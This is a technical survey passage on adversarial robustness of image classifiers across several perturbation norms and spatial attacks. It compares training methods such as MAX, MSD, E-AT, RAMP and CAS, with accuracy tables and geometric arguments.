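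Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, trained a series of networks on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256, using more PGD steps for each successive network so that robustness to pixel changes rose. They then attacked the networks with rotations, shifts and similar transformations of the whole image, and with a "flow" attack that moves each pixel by its own small displacement. As pixel robustness rose, accuracy under whole-image transformations tended to fall, as Tramèr and Boneh's theory would suggest, but accuracy under the flow attack rose steadily on all three datasets.

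So not all spatial changes conflict with norm-bounded changes. Sun and colleagues explain the difference using saliency maps, which show how sensitive the network's output is to each pixel. Networks trained with PGD relied on a sparse set of pixels around an object's outline. Flow-trained networks did the same, but more noisily. Networks trained on whole-image transformations spread their sensitivity over many pixels and depended less on shape. This explanation is plausible, but the maps only show that the networks differ, and the conflict could have another cause.

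Training against pixel perturbations can help against small elastic warps, but training against warps may reduce robustness to pixel perturbations. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), a forerunner of the large grid by Kang and colleagues, training against elastic warps transferred poorly to other attacks and sometimes reduced robustness to them.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, measured such effects over a wider range of attacks. They took a CIFAR-10 network already trained against L∞ attacks, fine-tuned it against one attack type at a time for three epochs, and recorded how its robustness to each type changed. Their most detailed trade-off matrix covers 11 of the 21 attacks in their suite. Three are norm-bounded, and the other eight, which they call semantic, include fog, snow,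 blur, JPEG artefacts, wood-grain patterns and elastic warps.

Training against norm-bounded attacks improved robustness to most semantic attacks, but training against most semantic attacks reduced norm-bounded robustness. Even between norms, L∞ training improved robustness to L2 attacks, while L2 training reduced L∞ robustness. Wang and colleagues report that the entries of the matrix in their main text sum to −0.355, which they interpret as a net loss from fine-tuning on one attack at a time. The entries of the 11-attack version sum to about −1.58.

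Neither total is strong evidence for an unavoidable conflict, because each depends on which attacks are included. In the 11-attack version, training on wood-grain patterns and on JPEG artefacts contributes −2.18, while training on the other nine attacks contributes +0.60. Training on striped noise improved robustness to several other kinds of attack, including norm-bounded ones. The starting point also favours the lopsided result, because a network that is already robust to L∞ attacks has a lot of that robustness to lose. Training on some attacks even lowered robustness to those same attacks. Wang and colleagues attribute this to unstable early training, which suggests that three passes were too few to show the eventual effect of each kind of training.

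Their own explanation of the losses concerns the path of training. Let θ₁ be the weights before fine-tuning against one attack, Δθ the change in the weights, and R the average robust loss over that attack and an earlier one. For small steps, the change in R is at most about

−‖∇R(θ₁)‖ · ‖Δθ‖ · cos ψ + ½ λ ‖Δθ‖²,

where ψ is the angle between the gradient of R and the gradient of the loss on the new attack, and λ is the largest curvature of R at θ₁. If the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, the first term lowers the average loss, and it dominates when the step is short. The second term grows with the square of the step and eventually wins. Fine-tuning is safe when ‖Δθ‖ stays below 2‖∇R(θ₁)‖ cos ψ / λ. Past that length the guarantee lapses, and the network may lose more on the old attack than it gains on the new one.

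Better training can reduce a conflict that depends on step length. In the same paper, fine-tuning with a random attack type at each step raised average accuracy over the three norms from 31.1% to 53.8%, and over 18 semantic attacks from 35.9% to 49.0%. The L∞-trained starting network was therefore far from the point where robustness to one family of attacks can improve only if robustness to the other falls. However, adding more attack types to the training mix slightly but steadily lowered norm-bounded robustness, even with the method that Wang and colleagues designed to avoid such losses.

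Wang and colleagues also use "mutually exclusive perturbations" more loosely than Tramèr and Boneh. They apply it to any pair in which improving one kind of robustness inevitably degrades the other, so an unavoidable loss of one percentage point would qualify. Tramèr and Boneh's definition requires that no classifier beat guessing, and no experiment on images comes close to that. The best joint CIFAR-10 model classifies 61.1% of images correctly under both attacks, while guessing among the ten classes would get about 10%.

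### How much of the conflict is inherent

Theorem 1 would apply to photographs only if L∞ changes to the cats and L1 changes to the trucks produced the same pictures, which no observer could tell apart. But researchers choose perturbation sets to preserve the label, and a person can normally still recognise the object after either kind of change. Where that is so, a classifier robust to both exists in principle, and the remaining problem is whether training can find it. Tramèr and Boneh likewise say that distributions this simple need not be evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They suggest instead that current models learn superficial image statistics that behave like the weak features.

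The assumption that perturbations leave the true label unchanged can fail, though. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) examines attacks that change what the picture shows while the model's answer stays the same. A model trained to ignore every change within a ball will also ignore meaningful changes if the ball is large enough to contain them. The paper shows that robustness to large changes, under a norm that matches human perception badly, necessarily makes a model too insensitive to meaningful changes. It also finds some excess insensitivity at conservative radii. This conflict is inherent to a badly chosen perturbation set and can occur with a single norm.

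Even within the toy problem, the impossibility depends on the radii. In an appendix, Tramèr and Boneh keep α = 2, reduce the L∞ radius from 2η to 1.5η, and raise the L1 radius from 2 to 3. With 10,000 weak features, the L∞ radius falls from 0.04 to 0.03. A classifier now exists that is right on at least 65% of inputs whichever attack comes, although an attacker who combines the two perturbations can still reduce any classifier to guessing. It computes the sign of

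3 · sign(x₀) + (2/√d) · (x₁ + … + x_d).

Because the classifier uses only the sign of x₀, the L1 attacker can do limited damage there and must use the rest of the budget on weak features, where it has almost no effect. The weak features together outweigh a flipped x₀ most of the time. No linear classifier can be robust to both attacks at these radii.

The theorem also poorly predicts which norms will conflict on images. Flipping x₀ changes the input by an L2 distance of 2, so the proof of Theorem 1 applies equally to L∞ against L2. Yet in Croce and Hein's tests, CIFAR-10 networks trained against L∞ attacks reached 87% of the L2 specialist's accuracy. *RAMP* (2024) similarly reports that one pair of attacks among L∞, L1 and L2 accounts for the main trade-off.

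Some evidence suggests that adversarial training makes the norms more compatible. *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) compared L∞, L2 and L1 perturbations for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With ordinary training, the perturbations spread over a large part of the 3,072-dimensional input space. After adversarial training against a single attack type, all three kinds fell mostly within 250 directions. The paper attributes this to a flatter decision boundary, the surface where the network's answer changes. If the boundary were perfectly flat near an image, every attack would have to cross the same plane. But this overlap doesn't guarantee robustness to all three norms, since an L∞-trained ResNet-18 scored only 6.3% under L1 attacks in Croce and Hein's experiments.

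Architecture may matter most for spatial attacks. When an object shifts in an image, an ordinary convolutional network's activations shift with it, but the network has no such built-in rule for rotation or changes of scale. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) studies networks with built-in rules for these changes. In its theoretical analysis, the added symmetry smooths the gradients and allows tighter robustness bounds. The analysis concerns networks without adversarial training and doesn't show joint robustness to L∞ changes and rotations. Still, it makes it less safe to assume that a conflict measured on a standard network is a property of the images.

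Tramèr and Boneh's results suggest that some of the shortfall in their jointly trained networks is avoidable. On CIFAR-10, rotating or shifting an image leaves black pixels at its edges. A simple program could check for these pixels, then send marked images to the rotation specialist and all others to the L∞ specialist. This would match both specialists on average accuracy, at about 76.8%, compared with 73.0% for the best joint network. Adversarial training did not find this classifier, which has higher average accuracy, though Tramèr and Boneh note that it might not achieve the best union accuracy.

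Part of the five-point gap in union accuracy on CIFAR-10 could be inherent, but Tramèr and Boneh used one network design and one training set, and their ceiling comes from specialist models that better training would also improve. Separating the effect of the images from that of the method would require training joint and specialist models on increasing amounts of data to see whether the gap closes.

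## Training against several norms at once

Tramèr and Boneh's joint networks, which fell about five points short of their ceiling on CIFAR-10, came from two simple training recipes. Later researchers looked for stronger recipes and for cheaper ones. All of them replace the single perturbation set in the adversarial training formula with a union of sets. If B₁, B₂ and B∞ are the L1, L2 and L∞ balls, each with its own radius, the trainer looks for weights that solve

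min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over p in {1, 2, ∞} of max over δ in Bₚ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Standard PGD cannot search this union of norm balls because its gradient step and projection are each specific to one norm. The methods differ in how they get around this. Each takes a batch of labeled images, the current weights and the radii, and produces perturbed images for the next weight update.

### Attacking in each norm separately

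The two simple strategies are Tramèr and Boneh's MAX and AVG. In both, the trainer runs a full attack in every norm, so three norms give three altered copies of each image. MAX trains only on the copy with the highest loss and is meant to improve union accuracy. AVG trains on all three copies, averaging their losses, and is meant to improve average accuracy. If the losses on the L∞, L2 and L1 copies are 2.0, 0.4 and 1.9, MAX updates the model using only the L∞ copy, while AVG uses all three, with a mean loss of 1.43.

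Training against three attacks takes about three times as long as training against one. Croce and Hein timed a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for one epoch, a single pass through the training images. Ordinary L∞ adversarial training took 151 seconds, while the three-attack methods MAX and AVG took 466 and 479 seconds.

MAX discards two of the three attacks, even when the runner-up was almost as damaging, as in the example. AVG uses part of every update on attacks that the network already resists, although the norm the network handles worst limits its union accuracy. MAX also works poorly when one attack is too weak. If the L1 attack misses most of the damaging L1 changes, its copies have a low loss, so MAX seldom selects them and the network gets little L1 training, even though a better attacker could still fool it.

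Stochastic adversarial training (SAT), which Madaan and colleagues introduced in 2021, chooses one norm at random for each batch and runs only that attack. An epoch took 161 seconds in Croce and Hein's timing, barely more than L∞ training. SAT chooses each norm a third of the time, so its updates point on average in the same direction as the AVG updates, but with more noise. After full training, the two methods reached nearly the same union accuracy, 40.4% for SAT and 40.1% for AVG. Neither prioritizes the norm against which the network is least robust.

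### Why L1 attacks need sparse steps

A good L1 attack is harder to build than an L∞ or L2 attack. Under an L1 limit, the steepest step changes only the colour value with the largest gradient, so a short attack cannot use all of the allowed change. No value can move by more than 1, so ten such steps reach an L1 size of at most 10, below the usual limit of 12, and normally much less because few pixels are pure black or white. Moving all 3,072 values equally would also be ineffective, because each would move by only 0.004, about one image level, and most of the change would fall on values that barely affect the loss.

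Tramèr and Boneh's Sparse L1 Descent (SLIDE) lies between these extremes. In each iteration, the attacker does the following.

1. Compute the gradient, and ignore any colour value that is already at 0 or 1 if its gradient would push it past that limit.
2. Select the values whose gradients are largest in absolute size, above a chosen percentile. At the 99th percentile this leaves about 31 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 values.
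3. Move all the selected values by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of their gradients.
4. If the total change exceeds the L1 limit, project back onto the ball.

In Tramèr and Boneh's tests, SLIDE was more effective than the version that changes one input value per step and nearly as effective as EAD, a slower attack that solves a separate optimisation problem for each image.

Sparse steps don't guarantee that L1 training works. Maini and colleagues also changed several input values at a time in their L1 attack. A ResNet-18 they trained on that attack alone defended reasonably well against it, but its accuracy fell to 7.9% when they added L1 attacks that use the network's decisions rather than its gradients. Two years later, Croce and Hein's L1-trained ResNet-18 reached 59.5% at the same radius, so the low score came from the training, not from a limit on L1 robustness.

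### Multi steepest descent

Maini and colleagues argue that running a separate attack for each norm is short-sighted, because each attack searches only its own norm ball. Their multi steepest descent (MSD) builds a single perturbation, starting from δ = 0. At every iteration, it computes a candidate update for each norm and keeps the one with the highest loss.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
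2. From the current δ, take one L∞ step, one L2 step and one L1 step, and project each result onto the ball of its own norm. This gives three candidates.
3. Run the network on all three candidates and keep the one with the highest loss as the new δ.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of iterations, then train on x + δ.

The final perturbation always lies in at least one of the balls, so the attack is valid. But the perturbation may have moved between balls during the search, for example by starting as a faint pattern over the whole image and ending as a larger change to fewer colour values. With separate attacks, progress under one norm can't help the search under another.

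Each MSD iteration needs one backward pass for the gradient and three forward passes to compare the candidates, while ordinary PGD needs two passes in total. If forward and backward passes take about the same time, an MSD iteration takes about twice as long. Croce and Hein measured 306 seconds per epoch for MSD and 151 for L∞ training, which is consistent with this estimate.

Maini and colleagues compared the three methods on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using an L∞ radius of 0.03, slightly below the usual 8/255. All figures are percentages.

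| Method | Clean | L∞, 0.03 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAX | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| AVG | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

MSD's union accuracy is 6.4 points higher than that of AVG, the better of the simple schemes, and only one point below MSD's L∞ accuracy. MAX does much worse than the others under L1 attacks, perhaps because its L1 attack was too weak to be selected often enough.

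On MNIST the order of the simple schemes, MAX and AVG, reversed. At radii of 0.3 for L∞, 2 for L2 and 10 for L1, union accuracy was 58.4% for MSD, 42.1% for MAX and 34.9% for AVG. MAX and AVG were also hard to tune. Only 10% of the MAX settings that Maini and colleagues tried gave union accuracy above 40%, while about 40% of the MSD runs gave more than 50%. Even to get these results, they had to train AVG with an L1 radius of 12 instead of 10 and restart MAX's L1 attack more often. The weak runs generally looked robust until they were tested with a gradient-free attack. The MAX and AVG networks contained more of the threshold filters that Tramèr and Boneh had found on MNIST than the MSD networks did.

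MSD has its own tuning control, the relative step sizes of the norms. If the network is less robust in one norm, the trainer can enlarge that norm's step so that its candidates are chosen more often. But a norm with too small a step would rarely be chosen and would almost drop out of training.

MSD's lead over MAX disappeared when Croce and Hein trained ResNet-18 networks with each method at radii of 8/255, 0.5 and 12. Union accuracy was 44.0% for MAX and 43.9% for MSD. MAX did nine points better than in Maini and colleagues' experiment, despite a slightly larger L∞ radius and probably stronger attacks. The most likely reason is a better L1 attack during training, though the two experiments differ in other ways. Maini and colleagues' 47.0% for MSD was measured before the L1 version of AutoAttack existed, and might well be lower under that attack.

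### Leaving out the L2 attack

MAX, AVG, SAT and MSD all use every norm in training. Croce and Hein give a geometric argument that a trainer can skip the L2 attack if the radii are suitable, and their extreme-norm adversarial training (E-AT) uses only L1 and L∞ attacks.

In two dimensions the L1 ball is a diamond and the L∞ ball is a square. When neither contains the other, their union is an eight-pointed star, and the largest disc inside it touches the notches between the points. The convex hull of the two shapes is an octagon, which fills in the notches and so has room for a larger disc.

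With CIFAR-10's 3,072 colour values the notches are deep. To escape both balls, a change must move some value by more than 8/255 and have absolute changes that add up to more than 12. The shortest way to do this is to move one value by 8/255 and spread the remaining 11.97 evenly over the other 3,071 values. The L2 length of that change is

√( (8/255)² + 11.97²/3,071 ) ≈ 0.218.

(Croce and Hein give 0.2188, a slightly looser bound.) The largest L2 ball inside the union therefore has less than half the usual radius of 0.5. A network robust only on the union would not withstand an L2 attacker at that usual radius.

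A linear classifier has no such gap. Let w be its weights and m its margin on an image, meaning how far its score is from the point where the answer changes. An L∞ attacker with radius ε∞ can reduce the score by at most ε∞‖w‖₁, and an L1 attacker with radius ε₁ can reduce it by at most ε₁‖w‖∞. These are the same dual norms as in the gradient calculation for a single attack. If m is larger than both amounts, the classifier is robust to every perturbation in the hull.

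1. Every change in the hull is a blend βa + (1 − β)c of an L∞ change a and an L1 change c, with β between 0 and 1. Because the classifier is linear, the effect of the blend on the score is the same blend of the two separate effects. Both are smaller than m, so the answer doesn't change.
2. No entry of w is larger than ‖w‖∞, so the sum of the squared entries, ‖w‖₂², is at most ‖w‖∞ × ‖w‖₁. By assumption ‖w‖∞ is below m/ε₁ and ‖w‖₁ is below m/ε∞, so ‖w‖₂ is below m/√(ε₁ε∞).
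3. An L2 change of length r reduces the score by at most r‖w‖₂, which is less than m whenever r is at most √(ε₁ε∞).

With radii of 12 for L1 and 8/255 for L∞, √(ε₁ε∞) is 0.614. Croce and Hein report 0.6178 for the radius of the largest L2 ball in the hull, but their exact formula also gives 0.614. Both figures exceed 0.5, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the argument. On ImageNet they use radii of 255 for L1 and 4/255 for L∞, which give an L2 radius of 2, the same radius they test.

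Neural networks aren't linear, but most of the ones in these experiments are linear within each of many small regions of the input space, so Croce and Hein conjecture that the rule holds approximately. To test this, they fine-tuned one network with several pairs of radii, ranging from an L∞ radius of 16/255 and an L1 radius of 6 to an L∞ radius of 4/255 and an L1 radius of 24. All the pairs have nearly the same hull radius, but the radius of the largest L2 ball inside the union grows from 0.13 to 0.44. The resulting networks had similar L2 accuracies across the range of attack sizes, whereas they would have differed widely if the union determined L2 robustness.

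In an older experiment that bears on the same conjecture, Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker blend L∞ and L1 changes, which gives exactly the convex hull of the two balls. Their MAX-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 58.0% accuracy, compared with 61.1% when the attacker had to choose one norm for each image. The gap of about three points shows that the linear approximation is close but not exact. It can also fail badly for a strongly non-linear classifier. In one version of their toy problem, such a classifier can resist either attack alone, but no classifier can resist the blend.

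E-AT runs one attack per batch, L1 or L∞. Alternating them, or drawing one at random with equal chances, works well for full training. For short fine-tuning, Croce and Hein instead favour the norm with the higher error:

probability of L1 = err₁ / (err₁ + err∞),

where err₁ and err∞ are running averages of the network's error on recent L1 and L∞ batches. These errors come from training attacks that the trainer has already run, so the rule costs nothing extra. Take an L∞-trained network that fails on 92% of images under L1 and 52% under L∞. The rule would send about 64% of the batches to the L1 attack, and the share would fall towards one half as L1 robustness caught up.

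### Accuracy and cost compared

Croce and Hein compared the five methods under the same conditions, using the usual CIFAR-10 radii and testing with the two versions of improved PGD from AutoAttack. The middle columns show ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch, averaged over three runs. The next column shows an L∞-trained ResNet-18 after three epochs of fine-tuning with the same method. Accuracies are percentages.

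| Method | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Average | Union | Union after three-epoch fine-tuning | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAX | 80.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 53.4 | 44.0 | 42.2 | 466 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 53.4 | 43.9 | 42.6 | 306 |
| E-AT | 81.9 | 43.0 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 42.4 | 42.2 | 160 |
| SAT | 83.9 | 40.7 | 68.0 | 54.0 | 54.2 | 40.4 | 41.0 | 161 |
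| AVG | 84.6 | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 53.8 | 40.1 | 40.6 | 479 |

E-AT's union accuracy is 1.6 points lower than MAX's, but it trains in about a third of the time. Average accuracy is nearly the same for all the methods, and SAT ties for first on it despite being 3.6 points behind MAX on union accuracy. MAX and MSD have higher union accuracy because they are more accurate under L∞, the hardest norm at these radii, but their clean accuracy is lower.

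None of the methods reaches the 48.1% ceiling on union accuracy set by the L∞ specialist. MAX falls 4.1 points short, close to the gap of about five points that Tramèr and Boneh found with only two norms and smaller radii.

E-AT never uses an L2 attack in training, yet its 66.4% accuracy under L2 attacks matches that of MAX and MSD, which do train on them. Training on L1 alone already gives 64.9% under L2, so this result supports the geometric argument less than it seems to.

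### From one norm to three in a few epochs

The fine-tuning column suggests that a network already robust in one norm needs only three more epochs to get most of the benefit. Croce and Hein applied this to networks that would take a great deal of compute to train on several norms from scratch, using three epochs of E-AT on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. Each cell gives the accuracy before and after fine-tuning, in per cent.

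| Starting network | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** (8/255, 0.5, 12) | | | | |
| WideResNet-70-16, L∞-trained | 65.6 → 54.3 | 66.9 → 78.2 | 8.1 → 58.3 | 8.1 → 51.2 |
| WideResNet-70-16, L2-trained | 43.1 → 51.9 | 81.7 → 79.2 | 34.6 → 58.8 | 32.4 → 49.7 |
| ResNet-50, L∞-trained | 50.9 → 46.0 | 59.4 → 70.1 | 5.0 → 49.2 | 5.0 → 43.4 |
| ResNet-18, L1-trained | 22.0 → 40.3 | 64.8 → 68.1 | 60.3 → 55.7 | 22.0 → 40.1 |
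| **ImageNet** (4/255, 2, 255) | | | | |
| ResNet-50, L∞-trained | 29.8 → 27.3 | 17.7 → 41.1 | 0.0 → 24.0 | 0.0 → 21.7 |
| XCiT-S, L∞-trained | 41.7 → 36.4 | 45.3 → 51.3 | 2.7 → 28.4 | 2.7 → 26.7 |
| ResNet-50, L2-trained | 25.0 → 26.7 | 40.5 → 41.0 | 14.0 → 25.4 | 13.5 → 23.1 |

The WideResNet-70-16, a 70-layer network trained with extra images, gained 43 points of union accuracy, reaching 51.2%, and lost 11.3 points of L∞ accuracy. Its L2 accuracy rose to 78.2% although training used no L2 attacks, which is only 3.5 points below a network of the same design trained specifically for L2. The union accuracy was measured on 1,000 test images, so its standard error is about 1.6 points. It was the best multi-norm result that Croce and Hein knew of in 2022, but later methods have probably passed it.

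Starting from a better network helps, but only part of its advantage remains after fine-tuning. The L∞-trained WideResNet-70-16 began 14.7 points ahead of the L∞-trained ResNet-50 under L∞ and ended 7.8 points ahead in union accuracy. The fine-tuned networks are usually weakest under L∞ on CIFAR-10, but weakest under L1 on ImageNet. This may be why, on ImageNet, the L2-trained ResNet-50, which already had some L1 robustness, ended with higher union accuracy than the L∞-trained one.

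The initial adversarial training is necessary, because fine-tuning an undefended network in the same way gave uncompetitive robustness and low clean accuracy. Union accuracy improved steadily with more epochs, so stopping at three saves compute but does not maximize robustness. On ImageNet, choosing the norm at random did slightly worse than E-AT's weighted choice, with a union accuracy of 19.4% against 21.7% when fine-tuning the L∞-trained ResNet-50. Short fine-tuning on one new norm alone is riskier, because the network can lose much of its original robustness.

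### RAMP and S2O

RAMP (Jiang and Singh, 2024) adds a training term that aligns the network's scores on an image attacked in one norm with its scores on the same image attacked in another. If the scores agree, an image classified correctly under one attack should also be classified correctly under the other.

Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, start from the weights instead. They treat each weight as a random quantity and prove a bound of the form

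robust error on new images ≤ robust error on the training images + Ω,

where Ω depends partly on how strongly the weights are correlated with one another. Their method adds a penalty on those correlations to ordinary adversarial training. Computing the correlations exactly would be too expensive, so they estimate them from the covariance of the network's activations, and only in the last layer. The penalty adds about 20% to the time per epoch. The bound covers L2 perturbations only, so any benefit for the union of three norms is an experimental finding that the theory doesn't predict.

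Jin and colleagues added the penalty to RAMP and tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, at two sets of radii. They identify two comparison methods only by citation, but these are almost certainly E-AT and MAX. Accuracies are percentages.

| Method | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Radii 2/255, 0.5, 12** | | | | | |
| E-AT | 87.2 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 55.4 | 55.4 |
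| MAX | 85.6 | 72.1 | 63.6 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| RAMP | 86.3 | 73.3 | 64.9 | 59.1 | 59.1 |
| RAMP with S2O | 87.1 | 73.6 | 65.3 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| **Radii 8/255, 1.5, 12** | | | | | |
| E-AT | 83.5 | 41.0 | 25.5 | 52.9 | 25.5 |
| MAX | 74.6 | 42.9 | 35.7 | 50.3 | 35.6 |
| RAMP | 74.4 | 43.4 | 37.2 | 51.1 | 37.1 |
| RAMP with S2O | 74.9 | 43.4 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 37.5 |

The 59.9% can't be ranked against E-AT's 51.2% from 2022, because it was measured with an L∞ radius a quarter of the usual size. With the usual L∞ radius, Jin and colleagues got a best union accuracy of 37.5%, but they used an L2 radius three times the usual size, so this result can't be ranked against the other two either.

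In every row, union accuracy is within 0.1 points of accuracy under the most damaging norm. MAX already leaves almost no alignment error at these radii, so RAMP's advantage of 2.7 and 1.5 points must come from higher accuracy under the most damaging norm. S2O adds a further 0.8 and 0.4 points. Jin and colleagues don't report the spread over repeated runs for these figures, and differences that small could be chance.

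E-AT's shortcut of skipping the L2 attack works less well at the second set of radii. The hull of the L1 and L∞ balls contains an L2 ball of radius 0.614, far smaller than the tested radius of 1.5, so under Croce and Hein's rule the trainer should keep the L2 attack. E-AT scored 25.5% under L2, ten points below MAX. At the first set of radii, the L2 ball inside the hull has radius 0.307, which is also below the tested L2 radius, yet E-AT matched MAX under L2. The rule seems to be stricter than necessary when the shortfall is small.

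### Choosing among many attacks

Running twenty kinds of attack on every training batch takes too much computation. Calibrated Adversarial Sampling (CAS), a method by Wang and colleagues, runs one attack per batch, chosen from a suite of 21 that includes the three norms. They treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards and must divide the tries between options that have done well and options that remain poorly known.

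An attack's reward has two parts. The first is how fast the network's loss on that attack has been falling over its most recent batches. The second is a share of the changes in the losses on other attacks. Suppose the trainer ran ten batches between two fog batches, four of them L1, and the logarithm of the fog loss fell by 0.2 in that time. L1 training then gets credit for four tenths of the improvement, 0.08, multiplied by the weight that the trainer gives to fog. A rise in the fog loss would have lowered L1's reward in the same way. This method is crude, since the other six batches may have caused the whole change, but it needs no extra attacks.

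The trainer then computes a score for each attack,

exp(10R) + √( 2 ln N / n ),

where R is the payoff, N the number of batches so far and n the number that used this attack. The probability of choosing an attack is proportional to its score times its weight. After 1,000 batches the second term is 1.18 for an attack used ten times and 0.37 for one used a hundred times, so neglected attacks get another chance.

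Fine-tuning a ResNet-18 for ten epochs took 2,408 seconds with CAS and 47,241 seconds with AVG, about twenty times as long. The gain in robustness from CAS is less clear. Wang and colleagues report a weighted average in which the three norms together count for half. On CIFAR-10, CAS scored 51.8% and an E-AT baseline scored 51.5%, with standard deviations of about 0.3 points. For SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, they gave half the weight to snow, fog and blur instead, and CAS scored 57.8% and E-AT 56.3%, with standard deviations of about 0.7 points. CAS also had the highest clean accuracy on all three datasets.

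PCGrad, which removes conflicting components from the gradients of the different attacks, had a higher weighted average than CAS on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but required twenty times as much computation. CAS was also slightly worse than plain random choice on the three norms alone, averaging 52.9% against 53.8% on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues' main results are averages rather than union accuracies, so they don't show whether CAS protects against an attacker who picks the worst attack for each image. Their proof that CAS converges assumes a loss surface shaped like a single bowl, which they acknowledge is an idealisation for neural networks.

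### Several experts in one network

One set of weights may have to compromise between norms. A mixture-of-experts network instead keeps several versions of some layers, called experts, and uses a small component called a router to select one version for each input. *Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) applies this idea to L1, L2 and L∞ robustness.

They begin with two complete networks, one trained against L1 and the other against L∞. They then look for a curved path between the two sets of weights along which every intermediate network is also fairly robust. The path has the form

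(1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)ω + t²θ₂,

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two networks, t runs from 0 to 1, and training adjusts only the midpoint weights ω. For each batch the trainer draws a random t, builds the network at that point and attacks it with MSD. Networks near either end keep more of that end's robustness, and L2 accuracy peaks in between.

Zhang and Wang take the networks on this path that do best on clean images and on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks, and turn parts of them into four experts. Because an attacker could try to mislead the routers, for example by getting an L∞-attacked image sent to the L1 expert, they accept only networks whose accuracy under their weakest norm is within two points of the best on the path. To save memory, the experts share all layers except the three that respond most strongly to the attacks. A final round of training adjusts the experts and the routers.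 Updating only the 30% of midpoint weights with the largest initial gradients cut the time to train the path by about 36%, with little loss of robustness.

On CIFAR-100 at the usual radii, their WideResNet-28-10 raised union accuracy by 2.4 points over the better of two baselines, MSD and ERMC, an earlier path-based method. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a small vision transformer gained 2.1 points. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 also rose, from 54.7% with MSD to 58.3%. Union accuracy on CIFAR-100 is still low, since it can't exceed the new network's 19.7% accuracy under L∞.

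Zhang and Wang did not compare the method with MAX, E-AT or RAMP, so it is unknown whether it beats the strongest single networks. On CIFAR-100, they trained the two starting networks for 150 epochs each, then the path for 50 epochs and the experts for 50. A larger ordinary network trained with that much computation might achieve part of the gain. Choosing a single expert is an abrupt switch with no useful gradient, which can make PGD miss adversarial examples. The gradient-free part of AutoAttack, which Zhang and Wang used for testing, therefore matters more here than for an ordinary network.

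### Guarantees for several norms

All of these accuracies come from attacks, so they are upper bounds on true robustness. Certified training can instead provide lower bounds. For each image, it computes an upper bound on the loss anywhere in the ball and adjusts the weights to reduce that bound. If the bound is low enough, no attack in the ball can change the model's answer. With several norms, training can compute one bound for each ball and reduce the largest.

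The convex hull argument behind E-AT comes from research on provable robustness. Croce and Hein's 2019 paper uses a penalty to enforce robustness in L1 and L∞ during training, and the convex hull argument then gives guarantees for every norm in between. They concede that the method works only for small networks and fairly small radii. Jiang, Cheung and Singh, whose 2024 paper introduced the alignment error, also train for certified robustness in several norms.

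Gradient masking can't inflate certified accuracy, because a provable bound doesn't depend on whether an attack succeeds. But Tramèr and Boneh warned that certified accuracies are much lower than those of adversarial training, and that certifying robustness to several kinds of perturbation would probably widen the gap.

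## Rotations, warps, colour changes and combined attacks

A photograph rotated by a few degrees still shows the same object, but its pixel values can change far more than the usual norm limits allow. Shifting an image by one pixel can change a pixel on the border between black and white by the full range of 1, about 32 times the L∞ limit of 8/255. Norm-bounded training covers few of these changes, so researchers describe them by other quantities, such as angle or distance in pixels.

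### Rotations, flow fields and recolouring

A rotation combined with a translation (a shift) has three parameters: the angle θ and the shifts δu and δv. With the centre of the image at (0, 0), the pixel at (u, v) moves to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu
v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv.

The new positions rarely fall on the pixel grid, so the software computes each new value as a weighted average of the nearest pixels. A rotation of 30 degrees moves the corner of a CIFAR-10 image by about 11 pixels and does not move the centre.

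A warp gives every pixel its own displacement. The new value at (u, v) is the original value at (u + Δu, v + Δv), where Δu and Δv vary from pixel to pixel and together form a flow field. On CIFAR-10 this gives the attacker 2,048 parameters, enough to scramble the picture, so the attack must also keep the flow smooth. StAdv, which Xiao and colleagues introduced in 2018, looks for the flow that minimises

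max over i ≠ t of [ fᵢ(x′) ] − fₜ(x′) + τ · L_flow,

where x′ is the warped image, fᵢ is the network's score for class i, and t is the wrong class that the attacker wants. The term L_flow adds up the differences between the displacements of neighbouring pixels, and τ sets its weight. Elastic attacks such as the ones in Kang and colleagues' grid instead blur the flow field to make it smooth. Sun and colleagues replace the smoothness term with a limit on the size of the flow, so that they can run PGD on the flow itself.

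Colour attacks leave every pixel in place. ReColorAdv (2019) applies one function g to the colour of every pixel in the image, with a limit on how far g can move any colour. Two pixels of the same colour change in the same way, so the attacker can make a blue sky slightly greener but can't add noise to it. Brightness and hue attacks have only one parameter each. A brightness attack adds the same amount to every colour value, and a hue attack rotates every colour by the same angle around the colour wheel.

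A recolouring that changes no red, green or blue value by more than 8/255 lies inside the usual L∞ ball, so L∞ training already covers it. Larger colour changes and nearly all rotations are unseen attacks for an L∞-trained network.

### Finding the worst rotation

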